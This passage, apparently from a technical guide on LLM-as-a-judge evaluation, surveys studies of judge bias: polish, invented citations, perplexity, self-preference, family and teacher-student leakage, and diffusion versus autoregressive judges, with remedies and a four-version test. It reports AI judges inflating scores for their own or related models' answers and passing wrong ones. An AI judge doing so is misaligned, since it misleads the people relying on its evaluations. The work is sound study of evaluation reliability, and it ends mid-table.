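Yin and colleagues report no accuracy for the unaltered pairs, so it is hard to tell how many errors the added features caused. The last two columns can be compared, however, because both use questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct answer 99% of the time when the wrong one merely sounded confident, so it could evidently identify the correct answer to most of these questions. Its accuracy fell to 78.8% in the other column, probably because of the invented citations.

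Citations had little effect on the stronger judges in JudgeBiasBench. The questions may explain the difference, since a citation that directly supports a common false belief is likely to be more persuasive than one added to an ordinary chat reply. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that fake references and rich formatting also sway human judges.

Some of the strongest judges showed almost no bias towards elaboration. Xu, Zeng and colleagues combined true and false statements into sets of 30 answers to a factual question, and added authoritative-sounding but empty phrases to some answers. Five answers in each set were entirely correct. On average, the ranking based on GPT-4o-mini's verdicts had only 56% of the correct answers in its top five, while GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 found all of them. The samples were small, as GPT-5.1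 and Sonnet 4.6 were tested on three sets and Opus 4.8 on one. Claude Haiku 4.5 slightly favoured the terse answers.

### Why a judge might reward form

A judge may rely on how an answer is written when it cannot tell whether the content is right, which would explain why weaker judges tend to be easier to sway. But ability can't be the only cause. JudgeBiasBench also tests reward models, which output a score instead of a written verdict. Two of them, both based on Llama 3.1 8B, ranked about 83% of the original pairs correctly, yet the rewriting overturned 23.3% of one model's correct rankings and 11.4% of the other's.

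Claude Opus 4.6 also made mistakes that it had the knowledge to avoid. When Yin and colleagues had it review its verdicts on answers with invented citations, it typically identified the citation as fake and the claim as false, but still called the verdict unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question.

Training may be another cause. If the people or models that rate answers during training prefer polished ones, a judge can learn to treat polish as a sign of quality. Zhou, Huang and colleagues suggest this as one reason why judges with special training were often more biased than general-purpose models. They also showed that training data can change the bias by training two versions of Qwen2.5-7B as reward models with the same method, but giving one extra pairs in which the worse answer had the attractive feature. Its sensitivity was 14.4%, compared with 33.3% for the other. This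 doesn't prove that training created the bias.

The third explanation is that judges favour text they find probable. *Perplexity* measures how improbable a text is to a given model:

PPL = exp( −(1/T) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

Here T is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words), and p is the probability the model gives each token, given the tokens before it. If a text has two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, their geometric mean is 0.25 and the perplexity is 1/0.25 = 4, the same as for a choice among four equally likely tokens each time. Smooth, conventional phrasing usually has a lower perplexity than clumsy phrasing.

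In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) tested whether judges favour low-perplexity answers, meaning text the judge model rates as probable, more than people do. They used pairs of chatbot answers with human votes, grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers, and compared how often the judge and the human voters chose the first one. Four of six open models, including Vicuna-13B, favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. For most of the models, the effect was similar whether or not the judge had written the answer, so familiar wording may partly explain self-preference, the tendency of judges to rate their own answers more highly. Llama 2 and Llama 3 models showed the same pattern. The researchers could not test GPT-4 because they did not have access to the probabilities needed to calculate perplexity.

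This evidence is only a correlation, and low-perplexity answers may also differ from others in ways that affect judges' ratings but not people's. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) examined whether perplexity could explain why judges often prefer answers in English to answers in other languages. They calculated perplexity only over the words that carried the answer, after GPT-4.1 had put each answer into the judge's usual phrasing. For M-Prometheus-14B, a model trained to judge in several languages, the correlation between preference and the difference in perplexity was about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in preference.

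The language of the answer also mattered when the difference in perplexity was the same. Adding language to the statistical model improved the predictions most for languages with little training text, such as Yoruba. Zhou, Luo and colleagues warn that errors in their perplexity figures may have led them to underestimate perplexity's role. They also compared English with other languages, so their result doesn't settle whether perplexity explains a preference for smooth English over clumsy English.

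*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) also provides evidence that perplexity does not fully explain self-preference. Among the quarter of answers with the lowest perplexity, judges still favoured their own work on programming tasks, with a ratio of 1.48, where 1 means no self-preference. On health conversations the ratio was only 1.03. Perplexity therefore seems to be one of several causes and to vary in importance by task.

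### A test with four versions of each answer

A team can measure fluency bias in its own judge without knowing the cause. The test needs four versions of each answer, correct or wrong and plain or polished. This is what they might look like for the question about February 1900:

| | Plain | Polished |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "The days are 28 between these dates, since not a leap year was 1900." | "Because 1900 was not a leap year, the two dates are 28 days apart." |
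| Wrong | "The days are 29 between these dates, since a leap year was 1900." | "Because 1900 was a leap year, the two dates are 29 days apart." |

The two answers in each row make the same claims in the same number of words. Suppose the judge scores 200 such sets and passes the following shares of answers. The numbers are invented.

| | Plain | Polished | Effect of polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers passed | 90% | 96% | +6 points |
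| Wrong answers passed | 15% | 35% | +20 points |

The top row gives the judge's *true-pass rates* and the bottom row its *false-pass rates*. The judge passed 15% of the wrong answers even when they were written plainly, so polish did not cause those errors. The increases of 6 and 20 points are the fluency bias.

If a model is right on a share a of the questions, and the judge has a true-pass rate t and a false-pass rate f for its style of writing, the expected score is

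score = a × t + (1 − a) × f

If a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 15% of wrong ones when they are written plainly, a plain-writing model that is right 70% of the time scores 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.15 = 67.5%. If the judge accepts 96% of correct answers and 35% of wrong ones when they are polished, a polished model that is right 65% of the time scores 0.65 × 0.96 + 0.35 × 0.35 = 74.7%, about seven points higher despite being less accurate. Polishing the first model's answers without correcting any of them would raise its score to 77.7%. The judge's bias toward polished wrong answers matters most for weak models, because they give more wrong answers.

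These pass rates can also help correct a score, if the answers in the test resemble those in the real evaluation.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, ran a larger experiment of this kind on 600 research ideas. DeepSeek-V3 wrote 15 variants of each idea. Some changed only the presentation, for example by adding a grand vision or exaggerating the novelty, and others removed the substance or introduced a flaw. Judges scored the sound, plain version above the weak, persuasive one in 55.4% of pairs. Ties counted as failures, so this figure doesn't necessarily mean the judges were close to guessing.

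Their measure of how much style affects the scores illustrates a trap. For a judge's score J, it is the average size of

(J_styled − J_plain) − (J_paraphrase − J_plain) = J_styled − J_paraphrase

The plain score cancels out, leaving the difference in score between the styled version and a simple paraphrase. The measure ignores the sign of this difference, so a judge whose scores vary at random gets a figure above zero even if style has no effect on average. Subtracting pass rates, as in the table above, avoids this because random changes in opposite directions tend to cancel.

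To build the four-version test:

1. Choose about 200 questions from the real test, or very similar ones, with reference answers that people have checked.
2. Write a correct and a wrong answer to each in plain language. Use mistakes that the evaluated models really make, because crude mistakes are too easy to spot.
3. Have a model that is neither the judge nor under evaluation polish both answers. Tell it to keep the claims, length, layout and degree of certainty.
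4. Have a person compare each polished answer with its original. A rewriting model may correct a mistake without being asked, which would make the judge look biased when it was right to pass the answer.
5. Add a paraphrase of each plain answer that reads no better. This shows how often rewording alone changes the verdict.
6. Send every version to the judge separately, in random order and with the usual rubric. A pairwise judge needs a different set-up, in which it chooses between the plain correct answer and the polished wrong one, in both orders.
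7. Compare the verdicts pair by pair. In the invented example, polish might turn 46 of the 200 wrong answers from a fail to a pass and 6 from a pass to a fail. The formula for a rubric revision applies here too. It gives a shift of 20 points with a 95% margin of about 6.5.
8. Repeat the test for formatting, length, tone and citations, changing one of them at a time.

### What the remedies achieve

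Giving the judge reference answers lets it check the content, which should make it rely less on form. Reference answers helped GPT-4 in the small mathematics test by Zheng and colleagues. More recently, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) scored free-text answers from 15 models against answers written by experts. The resulting ranking of the models had a rank correlation above 0.88 with the ranking from experts who marked the answers blind, which supports using reference answers. But the study did not repeat the scoring without them, so it doesn't show how much they helped.

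Another approach is to have the judge split an answer into separate claims and check each one before giving a verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested something close to this on summaries. The judge wrote notes on each criterion, quoting evidence for them, and could not change them afterwards. It then scored the summaries from those notes alone. The judges were five small open models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Most tests used pairs of summaries with the same content, one rewritten to be wordier or more assertive. The table shows how far the share of verdicts moved towards the rewritten summary.

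| Instructions to the judge | Wordier summary | More assertive summary |
|---|---|---|
| Give a verdict and a brief reason | 4 to 11 points | 4 to 11 points |
| Consider four criteria, then give a verdict | 9 to 14 points | 8 to 14 points |
| Quote evidence, then score, then give a verdict | 0 to 2 points | 0 to 2 points |

Listing four criteria, including fluency, made the bias worse. Tapwal and colleagues think an assertive tone earned extra credit on criteria of this kind. The evidence-first method used the same four criteria, so the difference in results seems to come from quoting evidence. Judges using that method called 82% to 94% of equal pairs ties, which was the right answer in this test, but the study does not show that the method finds the better summary when one is better.

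Asking for separate style and correctness scores lets a team see when the two diverge. For the Colombian legal questions, the correlation between relevance and correctness scores was −0.46, so answers rated more relevant tended to be rated less correct. A single combined score would have hidden this. The two scores should come from separate requests, since judges that score several criteria together often give them all nearly the same score.

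Ji and colleagues trained a small module to describe an idea's style to the judge before it scored the idea. With the module, the judge scored the sound, plain idea above the weak, persuasive one in 89.9% of pairs, up from 55.4%. Their measure of sensitivity to style improved only slightly, from 0.566 to 0.501, so most of the gain must have come from something other than reduced sensitivity to style. The module identifies the type of rewriting, and the types in this test include hollow and flawed ideas, so it may have revealed to the judge which ideas were weak.

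The easiest remedy is to tell the judge about the bias. Yin and colleagues tried warning the judge before it gave its verdict and, separately, asking it to check its verdict for bias afterward.

| Judge | Invented citations: no remedy | Warning | Self-review | Length: no remedy | Warning | Self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% | 94.0% | 95.2% | 98.6% |
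| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% | 95.0% | 94.4% | 95.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% | 76.4% | 75.4% | 91.6% |

A warning worked best against citation bias, and self-review worked best against length bias. For formatting bias, the warning lowered the accuracy of all three judges by 0.4 to 0.8 points. Self-review costs more because it needs extra requests. In most of the tests on Claude Opus 4.6, a general instruction to look for any bias worked nearly as well as one that named the bias.

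These gains may partly be an overcorrection. In every pair with a citation, the wrong answer had it, so a judge that marked down all citations would have scored 100%. Something like this may have happened when Zhou, Huang and colleagues trained judges against bias. Their Llama-3.1-8B reward model became more accurate on the altered pairs (83.7%) than on the originals (77.2%), although the altered pairs were meant to mislead it. It had probably learned to treat the attractive features as signs of a worse answer. The four-version test would reveal an overcorrection, because the judge would pass fewer polished correct answers than plain ones.

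A remedy for one bias can also make another worse. When Soumik had the judges reason step by step, Claude Sonnet 4's preference for markdown fell from 0.68 to 0.49, but GPT-4o's preference for longer answers rose from −0.04 to +0.26. Step-by-step reasoning still raised Claude's accuracy from 74% to 87% on LLMBar, a set of pairs in which the worse answer is often superficially attractive. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy stayed at 83.5%.

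### Why verdicts alone cannot separate style from quality

Some teams keep the judge unchanged and try to correct the results for its style bias. For instance, if the judge often favors long answers, they estimate how much length raises a score and lower the scores of long answers accordingly. In July 2026, Xu, Zeng and colleagues proved that comparisons between answers do not contain the information needed for this correction.

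Their proof starts from a standard model of pairwise judging. Leaving out the effect of order, the probability that the judge prefers answer a to answer b is

P(a beats b) = σ( θ_a − θ_b + c(x_a − x_b) )

Here θ is the quality of an answer, x is 1 if it is polished and 0 if it is plain, and c is the credit the judge gives for polish. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Now pick any number δ, raise the quality of every polished answer by δ, and reduce the credit for polish by the same amount:

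(θ_a + δx_a) − (θ_b + δx_b) + (c − δ)(x_a − x_b) = θ_a − θ_b + c(x_a − x_b)

Every probability stays the same, so no set of verdicts can be evidence for one value of δ over another. For example, a plain answer might appear to be worth 2 points and a polished one 2.5. If polish earns no credit, the polished answer is better. If polish earns 1 point, the polished answer is really worth 1.5, and the plain one is better. The judge would give the same verdicts in both cases.

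More data doesn't help estimate c. Xu, Zeng and colleagues increased the number of comparisons 26-fold and gained no information about it. Programs that report a corrected score rely on a built-in assumption, usually that polish and quality are unrelated.

The correction works when that assumption is true. In the sets of 30 answers, where the team had added the elaboration independently of quality, Llama-3.1-8B found 50% of the best five answers without the correction and 82% with it. On SummEval, a collection of news summaries with human scores, longer summaries tended to be better, and the correction lowered the judge's success at finding the best ones from 52% to 43%. On Nectar, a set of chatbot answers ranked by GPT-4, success fell from 58% to 52%. GPT-4 may itself have favoured longer answers. In simulations, the correction began to do harm once the correlation between style and quality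 reached between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the set-up.

Showing the judge the same content in two styles can supply the missing information. Both versions have the same quality, so θ cancels, and any preference that remains after accounting for order must come from the style. The four-version test relies on the same principle. It measures how much credit the judge gives for style, but people have to decide whether the style deserves any. If headings help readers find the answer, removing all credit for them would make the ranking less useful.

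The alternative is to check the correction against a few trusted verdicts, from people or a much stronger judge. Xu, Zeng and colleagues applied the correction only if the corrected ranking agreed with these verdicts at least as well as the uncorrected one did. With ten or more trusted verdicts, this rule never applied the correction in sets where style reflected quality, although the data are consistent with a failure rate of up to 6%. But with 40 trusted verdicts, it also applied the correction in only 59% of the cases where style was misleading. The check has to be repeated for each judge, task and feature of style. The benefit of correcting GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, for example, depended on the task. On one group of LLMBar pairs with a deceptively attractive wrong answer, a correction for length and formatting, fitted using human labels, raised its agreement with people from 58% to 86%.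 On the ordinary pairs, where length was a fair guide to quality, agreement fell from 94% to 93%.

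## Choosing a judge that does not favour the model it marks

Fluency bias helps any model that writes smoothly. A judge may also favour particular models because they resemble it, and they can resemble it in four ways.

| What the judge and the evaluated model share | Example |
|---|---|
| The model itself | GPT-5 marks its own answers |
| The *family*, meaning the developer or line of descent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 marks Claude Haiku 4.5 |
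| The *architecture*, meaning the structure of the network | One transformer marks another from a different developer |
| The *generation paradigm*, meaning the way of producing text | Mercury-2 marks LLaDA-2.1-flash, and both are diffusion models |

Most chatbots are *autoregressive*, meaning they write one token after another. A *diffusion* model refines many tokens at once. The four forms do not always occur together. Nemotron-3-Super and Gemma-4-26B-A4B are both autoregressive, but their architectures differ because Nemotron combines transformer layers with Mamba layers. DiffusionGemma and Gemma-4-26B-A4B share a family and an architecture but differ in paradigm, because DiffusionGemma is a diffusion model.

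### Why a higher score is not yet bias

A judge may give its own answers the highest scores because they are the best. Suppose a judge gives its own answers an average of 8 and another model's answers 6. If careful people also give 8 and 6, there is no bias. If they give 7 and 6, the judge has added a point to its own answers. Chen, Wang and colleagues argue in *Beyond the Surface* that the usual measure, the raw difference between the two averages, mixes bias with quality. They use trusted "gold" judgments to stand for the true quality.

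Without trusted judgments, researchers can hold the answers fixed and change the judge. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, show how much this matters. Judges from four families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) compared the families' answers in pairs. The average support that judge j gives family c is

P(j, c) = 0.5 + b_c + γ_jc

Here b_c is the strength of family c's answers and γ_jc is judge j's particular liking for them. Both are deviations from an average, so the b values add up to zero, and so do the γ values for each judge and for each family. For family f, there are two possible comparisons:

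- One judge, different answers: its support for its own family minus its average support for the other three = (4/3)(b_f + γ_ff)
- The same answers, different judges: support from the family's own judge minus the average from the other three judges = (4/3)γ_ff

The factor is 4/3 because the other three γ values average −γ_ff/3. Only the comparison between judges removes the effect of answer quality, b_f. The results for two families show the difference.

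| | Qwen | Yi |
|---|---|---|
| Own judge's support for this family | 62.0% | 49.7% |
| Own judge's average support for the other families | 46.0% | 50.1% |
| Other judges' average support for this family | 54.4% | 42.1% |
| Gap within one judge | +16.0 points | −0.4 points |
| Gap between judges | +7.6 points | +7.6 points |

The Qwen and Yi judges favoured their own families equally. But comparing the scores each judge gave its own family with those it gave other families makes Qwen look very biased and Yi fair, because Qwen had the strongest answers and Yi the weakest.

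Comparing judges has limits too. As in the translation study, the outside judges may have biases of their own. The comparison also shows only that the judges disagree, not which is closer to the truth.

### Self-preference under a rubric

Checkable criteria should leave little room for favouritism, but *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* found it even there. The researchers turned the tests in LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, into yes-or-no criteria. Twelve judges decided whether each program met them, and the real test results supplied the right verdicts. The measure uses only the criteria that a program failed:

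ratio = (share of its own failures that the judge passes) / (average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes)

A lenient judge raises both shares, so this effect largely cancels out in the ratio. The ratio was clearly above 1 for eight of the twelve judges. Four of the twelve are shown here.

| Judge | Own failures passed | Unrelated models' failures passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 |
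| gpt-oss-120b | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 |
| Qwen3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 |

GPT-5's figure overstates its favouritism, because a strong programmer's mistakes are harder to spot than a weak one's. On 209 tests that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed, GPT-5 was still 5.5 times as likely to pass its own program. Some of that may not be favouritism either, because a model that misreads a problem when writing a program can misread it again when marking it.

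The effect was weaker on IFEval, which checks simple instructions such as "no commas". Eleven judges had ratios above 1, but only two were clearly above it. On HealthBench's health conversations, six judges favoured themselves and four were harder on themselves than on others. GPT-5 gave itself more than four extra points out of 100, which could decide a close ranking. HealthBench has no objective verdicts, so the reference was a majority vote of five judges.

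Familiar wording explains only part of self-preference, which persisted among low-perplexity answers on two of the three benchmarks. The exception was IFEval, where the ratio was 0.94. That analysis covered nine open models but not GPT-5 or the Claude models. More reasoning did not reduce self-preference on IFEval. A majority vote of five judges from different families lowered the ratio for GPT-5's programs from 20.2 to 4.2, which is still far above 1.

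### When judges do not know the author

All twelve of those judges date from 2025. Two studies of newer judges reached apparently opposite conclusions about whether hiding the author's name solves the problem.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style from the test by having models choose story ingredients instead of writing text. Ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each chose 20 ingredients from a list of 200, and repeated this 30 times. The same ten models then scored all 300 sets from 1 to 7 on four qualities, such as originality, without knowing which model had chosen them. A simple program could still identify the right model half the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

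Kimi K2.6 scored its own sets 1.09 points above the others and GPT-5.5 scored its own 0.86 above, while Qwen3.6-35B scored its own 0.90 below. To separate this from quality, the team fitted

score = β₀ + β_S · self + u_judge + u_author + u_set + ε

Here self is 1 if the judge chose the set and 0 if not. The three u terms adjust for the judge's strictness, the general quality of a model's choices and the quality of the individual set, and ε is what remains. Self-preference, β_S, was 0.18 points for all ten judges and 0.003 without Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which gave nearly every set one of two adjacent scores. Individual judges may still have been unfair. When the statistical model included all ten judges and let β_S vary between them, there was again no clear average effect, but the effect varied widely between judges, with a standard deviation of 0.4 to 0.6 points.

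The team then told the judges that a set was either "your own selection" or the work of another language model. Half the labels were false. The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points on average compared with the other label, regardless of who had chosen the set. Most judges raised scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another model's, but GPT-5.5 only lowered them for the latter. With 90 research proposals that Claude Haiku 4.5 had rewritten in a uniform style, the "own" label still raised the overall score by 0.20 points out of 10, although it lowered the score for feasibility.

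*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) found that models strongly favour their own answers under blind judging. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model wrote which. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places nearer the top than the average rank the other seven gave it.

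| Judge | Self-preference in places | Comparisons its own answer won |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.73 | 30.2% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 | 18.8% |

The right-hand column shows again why raw preference is misleading. Claude Opus 5 nearly always put itself first, but the other judges usually put it first too. The Qwen models ranked themselves near the bottom, but still higher than the other judges ranked them. When a judge moves its own answer up, it also pushes the rest down a little. If all eight judges did this equally, the downward push would account for only about an eighth of the 1.22 places.

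Removing the rubric left the effect at 1.26 places, and showing the names reduced it slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15. Doctors had not finished marking the answers, so it is not yet clear whether the authors or the outside judges were closer to expert opinion.

The two studies are compatible if judges respond to how an answer is written. The medical answers carried each model's style and its idea of a good answer, while the story sets carried no style. The labels also differed. "Your own selection" leaves no doubt about authorship, but a judge may not recognise a product name as its own. Hiding authorship therefore removes one source of bias easily, but a judge can still favour writing like its own.

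### Relatives and students

A model is also not a neutral judge of other models from its own family. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, no judge marked its own text, yet each family received more support from its own judge than from the others. The gap was 8.4 points for Gemma, 7.6 for Yi and Qwen, and 3.4 for Llama. Controlling for human verdicts on 248 of the answer pairs left this family effect almost unchanged. Controlling for the probability the judge assigned to each answer reduced it by 61%, though this correlation does not prove a cause.

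The judges reversed their choice in 55% of pairs when the order changed. Awuni and colleagues counted those pairs as ties, which may hide some family preference. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

In newer work by Ansari and colleagues, judges ranked the two answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. That average combines a judge's own answer with its sibling's. If it counts every combination equally, the two averages (1.27 and 1.22) imply a lift of about 1.4 places for a judge's own answer and 1.2 for its sibling's. Replacing a judge with its sibling would then do very little to reduce the favouritism.

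A judge can also favour a model from another developer that learned from its answers. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, trained copies of Mistral-7B on 30,000 answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B. The three teachers then judged contests between their students. For each student, the measure of leakage is

(W_teacher − W_average) / W_average

W_teacher is the student's win rate when its own teacher judges, and W_average is the mean of that rate and its win rate when the rival's teacher judges. If a student wins 60% of contests when its own teacher judges and 40% when the rival's teacher does, the leakage is (60 − 50) / 50 = 20%. The final score averages the leakage over the two students. The results below are for students of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or related models.

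| Link between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers | Leakage |
|---|---|
| They are the same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same series (GPT-4 Turbo as judge, GPT-4o as writer) | 8.9% |
| Same developer, earlier series (GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge) | 2.8% |

Leakage was therefore almost as large after a second round of training. The figure for the earlier series may be low partly because the judges were weaker and their verdicts noisier. Leakage also depends on the pair of models, as there was none between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 (−0.1%). It was smallest on questions with a definite answer, such as those in mathematics.

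The judges could not reliably recognise their students' answers, although a small classifier identified the right student 82% of the time, so asking a judge whether it recognises an answer is a poor check for bias. Rewriting the answers to remove their style cut leakage between the GPT and Gemini students from 17.5% to 9.0%, which supports the idea that judges respond to familiar writing.

On pairs with human labels, Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 wrongly chose its student 17.8 points more often than it wrongly chose the other model. An adjustment based on a separate set of answers reduced this gap to 7.3 points, but special instructions to the judge did not help. Ansari and colleagues tested newer judges, but not on models trained on a judge's answers.

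*When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* describes a similar problem in search systems. Developers can use a judge inside a system, for example to reorder its results, and people find the results better. But if the same judge then scores the system, a ranking based on those scores no longer measures what it should.

### Diffusion and autoregressive judges

*Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro, 2026) examines whether the way a model generates text affects its judgments. An autoregressive judge reads in order, so it cannot take the second answer into account when it reads the first. A diffusion model can in principle read in both directions, which might make it less sensitive to the order of the answers. The two open diffusion judges in the study read in both directions only in part.

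The team paired three diffusion judges with three autoregressive ones of similar ability. Each of the six models answered 150 questions, and each then scored all the answers from 1 to 10, which gave 5,400 scores. For each judge j, the team fitted

S_imj = α + β · C_im + γ · own + λ · paradigm + ε

- S_imj is the score that judge j gives model m's answer to question i.
- C_im is the average score that the other five judges give the same answer. It stands in for quality, and β shows how closely the judge follows it.
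- *own* is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, so γ is self-preference.
- *paradigm* is 1 if another model of the judge's own paradigm wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, so λ is *paradigm bias*. A negative λ means that the judge marks its own paradigm down.
- α is a constant that reflects the judge's general strictness, and ε is the part of the score that the other terms leave unexplained.

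The judge's own answers count only towards γ, so self-preference cannot pass for paradigm bias. The table lists the judges in their pairs.

| Judge | Paradigm | Agreement with people | Self-preference γ | Paradigm bias λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury-2 | Diffusion | 0.27 | +0.27 | −0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Autoregressive | 0.30 | −0.03 | −0.21 |
| LLaDA-2.1-flash | Diffusion | 0.22 | +0.12 | +0.01 |
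| Nemotron-3-Super | Autoregressive | 0.21 | +0.49 | −0.03 |
| DiffusionGemma | Diffusion | 0.32 | +0.54 | −0.46 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Autoregressive | 0.30 | +0.82 | +0.09 |
| All six together | | | +0.38 | −0.07 |

If the other judges rated three answers equally, DiffusionGemma would give its own answer 0.54 points more than one from Claude Haiku 4.5, and would give one from Mercury-2 0.46 points less than the Haiku answer. Self-preference was statistically clear for four of the six judges, two from each paradigm. Paradigm bias was clear only for DiffusionGemma and Claude Haiku 4.5, and both marked their own paradigm down. The pooled paradigm bias of −0.07 fell just short of significance (p = 0.054). These results give no sign that judges generally favour their own paradigm.

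The agreement figures are a version of kappa that gives half credit when one side calls a tie and the other picks a winner. The diffusion judges averaged 0.003 lower than the autoregressive ones (95% interval −0.042 to +0.045). Casu and colleagues call the two kinds of judge equivalent within a margin of 0.05. That margin is fairly wide given an average agreement of only about 0.27, but people did not agree much better with one another (0.30 to 0.41).

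The diffusion judges also repeated their verdict 4.9 points more often, but without Claude Haiku 4.5 the lead shrinks to 0.9 points and could be due to chance.

### What the Gemma pair can show

Google built DiffusionGemma by retraining Gemma 4 as a diffusion model, using less than a tenth as many tokens as Gemma 4's training. The two judges therefore share a family, an architecture and most of their training, but differ in paradigm. They agreed with people about equally, and DiffusionGemma judged five to seven times faster on the same hardware. Their paradigm biases, −0.46 and +0.09, differ by more than chance would explain. Casu and colleagues treat this as a comparison with the family held fixed.

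Two factors complicate the comparison between the judges. For DiffusionGemma, the other models of its own paradigm are Mercury-2 and LLaDA-2.1-flash, while for Gemma 4 they are Claude Haiku 4.5 and Nemotron-3-Super. If both judges favoured autoregressive answers equally, their values of λ would therefore have opposite signs. Each judge's close relative also belongs to the opposite paradigm, so any family preference lowers both values.

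Suppose, for illustration, that both judges add 0.275 points to every autoregressive answer and that each adds 0.55 points to its relative's answers, about as much as DiffusionGemma adds to its own. Averaged over the three models of the opposite paradigm, the family bonus is 0.18. DiffusionGemma's λ would then be −0.275 − 0.18, or about −0.46, and Gemma 4's would be 0.275 − 0.18, or about +0.09. These match the observed values, although neither judge in this illustration treats its own paradigm specially. Two assumed numbers can easily fit two results, so this may not be what happened, but the data do not show that changing the paradigm changed the bias. Casu and colleagues note that showing this would take several families with models in both paradigms.

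Six judges are also too few to represent two paradigms. The human comparison used 120 pairs of answers to only 20 questions, marked by five people who agreed moderately with one another. It measures agreement with human preferences, not whether a diffusion judge finds the factual errors of an autoregressive model, or the reverse. In the closest test of that, the judges had to notice fallacies planted in 500 mathematics and science answers. The diffusion judges noticed them about six points more often, but these were not mistakes that models of either paradigm had made on their own.

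### Choosing and reporting the judges

The best evidence therefore supports avoiding a judge from the same family or training lineage as the model it marks, but gives no good reason to choose or reject a judge for its paradigm alone. Bias varies so much between judges that a team also needs to measure it on its own test. In this invented example, three judges score the same answers from models A and B.

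| Judge | Model A | Model B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| From A's family | 78% | 70% | +8 |
| From B's family | 71% | 74% | −3 |
| From neither family | 73% | 71% | +2 |

Comparing leads removes the effect of each judge's general strictness. Compared with the outside judge, the judge related to A adds 6 points to A's lead and the judge related to B subtracts 5. Averaging the two related judges gives a lead of 2.5 points, close to the outside judge's 2, but only because their biases are similar in size. The biases of GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen 3.8 27B would not cancel out in this way, since their self-preference in the medical study was 2.94 and 0.32 places respectively.

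A team can choose its judges as follows. The numbers of judges and questions are rules of thumb.

1. **Trace the lineage.** For every evaluated model, note the developer, the base model and any model whose answers went into its training. Exclude judges that appear on the list, their siblings, and any model that helps to run the evaluated system. Developers often do not disclose training data, so treat an unknown lineage as a risk and not as independence.
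2. **Hide authorship.** Remove model names and phrases such as "As Claude" from the answers, file names and logs. Never tell a judge that an answer is its own. This does not hide the style.
3. **Use checkable criteria where possible.** On IFEval, judges favoured themselves more when they compared two answers than when they applied a rubric.
4. **Cross the judges with the models.** Have at least three judges from different families score every model's answers. If that costs too much, do it for about 200 questions. Do not drop only each judge's scores for its relatives and average the rest, because a strict judge would then lower some models' averages and not others'.
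5. **Compare the leads.** Calculate each model's lead separately for each judge, and resample the questions to get a margin of error. If the judges disagree about which model is ahead, have people read a sample of the answers without knowing who wrote them.
6. **Report every judge separately.** Give each judge's name, version, scores and agreement with people, as well as any average. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that judges have quite different preferences, which a single figure for agreement with people can hide. If the only suitable judge is related to an evaluated model, name the relationship next to the score.

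## Choosing a judge that does not share the model's mistakes

A judge with no bias toward any model can still pass a wrong answer if it makes the same mistake as the model that wrote it. In the leap-year example, a judge that treats 1900 as a leap year will pass "29 days" whichever model wrote it. Hiding the model's name does not prevent this, and a clearer rubric helps only if it contains the right answer.

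### How a fair judge passes wrong answers

In this invented example, a judge has no reference answer. It answers each four-option question itself and passes the evaluated model's answer if the two match. The judge is wrong on 20% of the questions.

If the judge's mistakes are independent of the model's, the judge is also wrong on 20% of the questions that the model got wrong. When it is wrong, it picks the model's wrong option a third of the time, so it passes 0.20 × 1/3, or about 7 of every 100 wrong answers. If the judge is instead wrong on half of those questions, and picks the model's wrong option in 60% of those cases, it passes 0.50 × 0.60, or 30 of every 100.

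The second judge and the model have *correlated errors*, meaning they make mistakes on the same items more often than they would if their errors were independent. An ordinary check on the judge can miss this. The table covers 1,000 questions, 700 of which the model answered correctly.

| | Independent mistakes | Overlapping mistakes |
|---|---|---|
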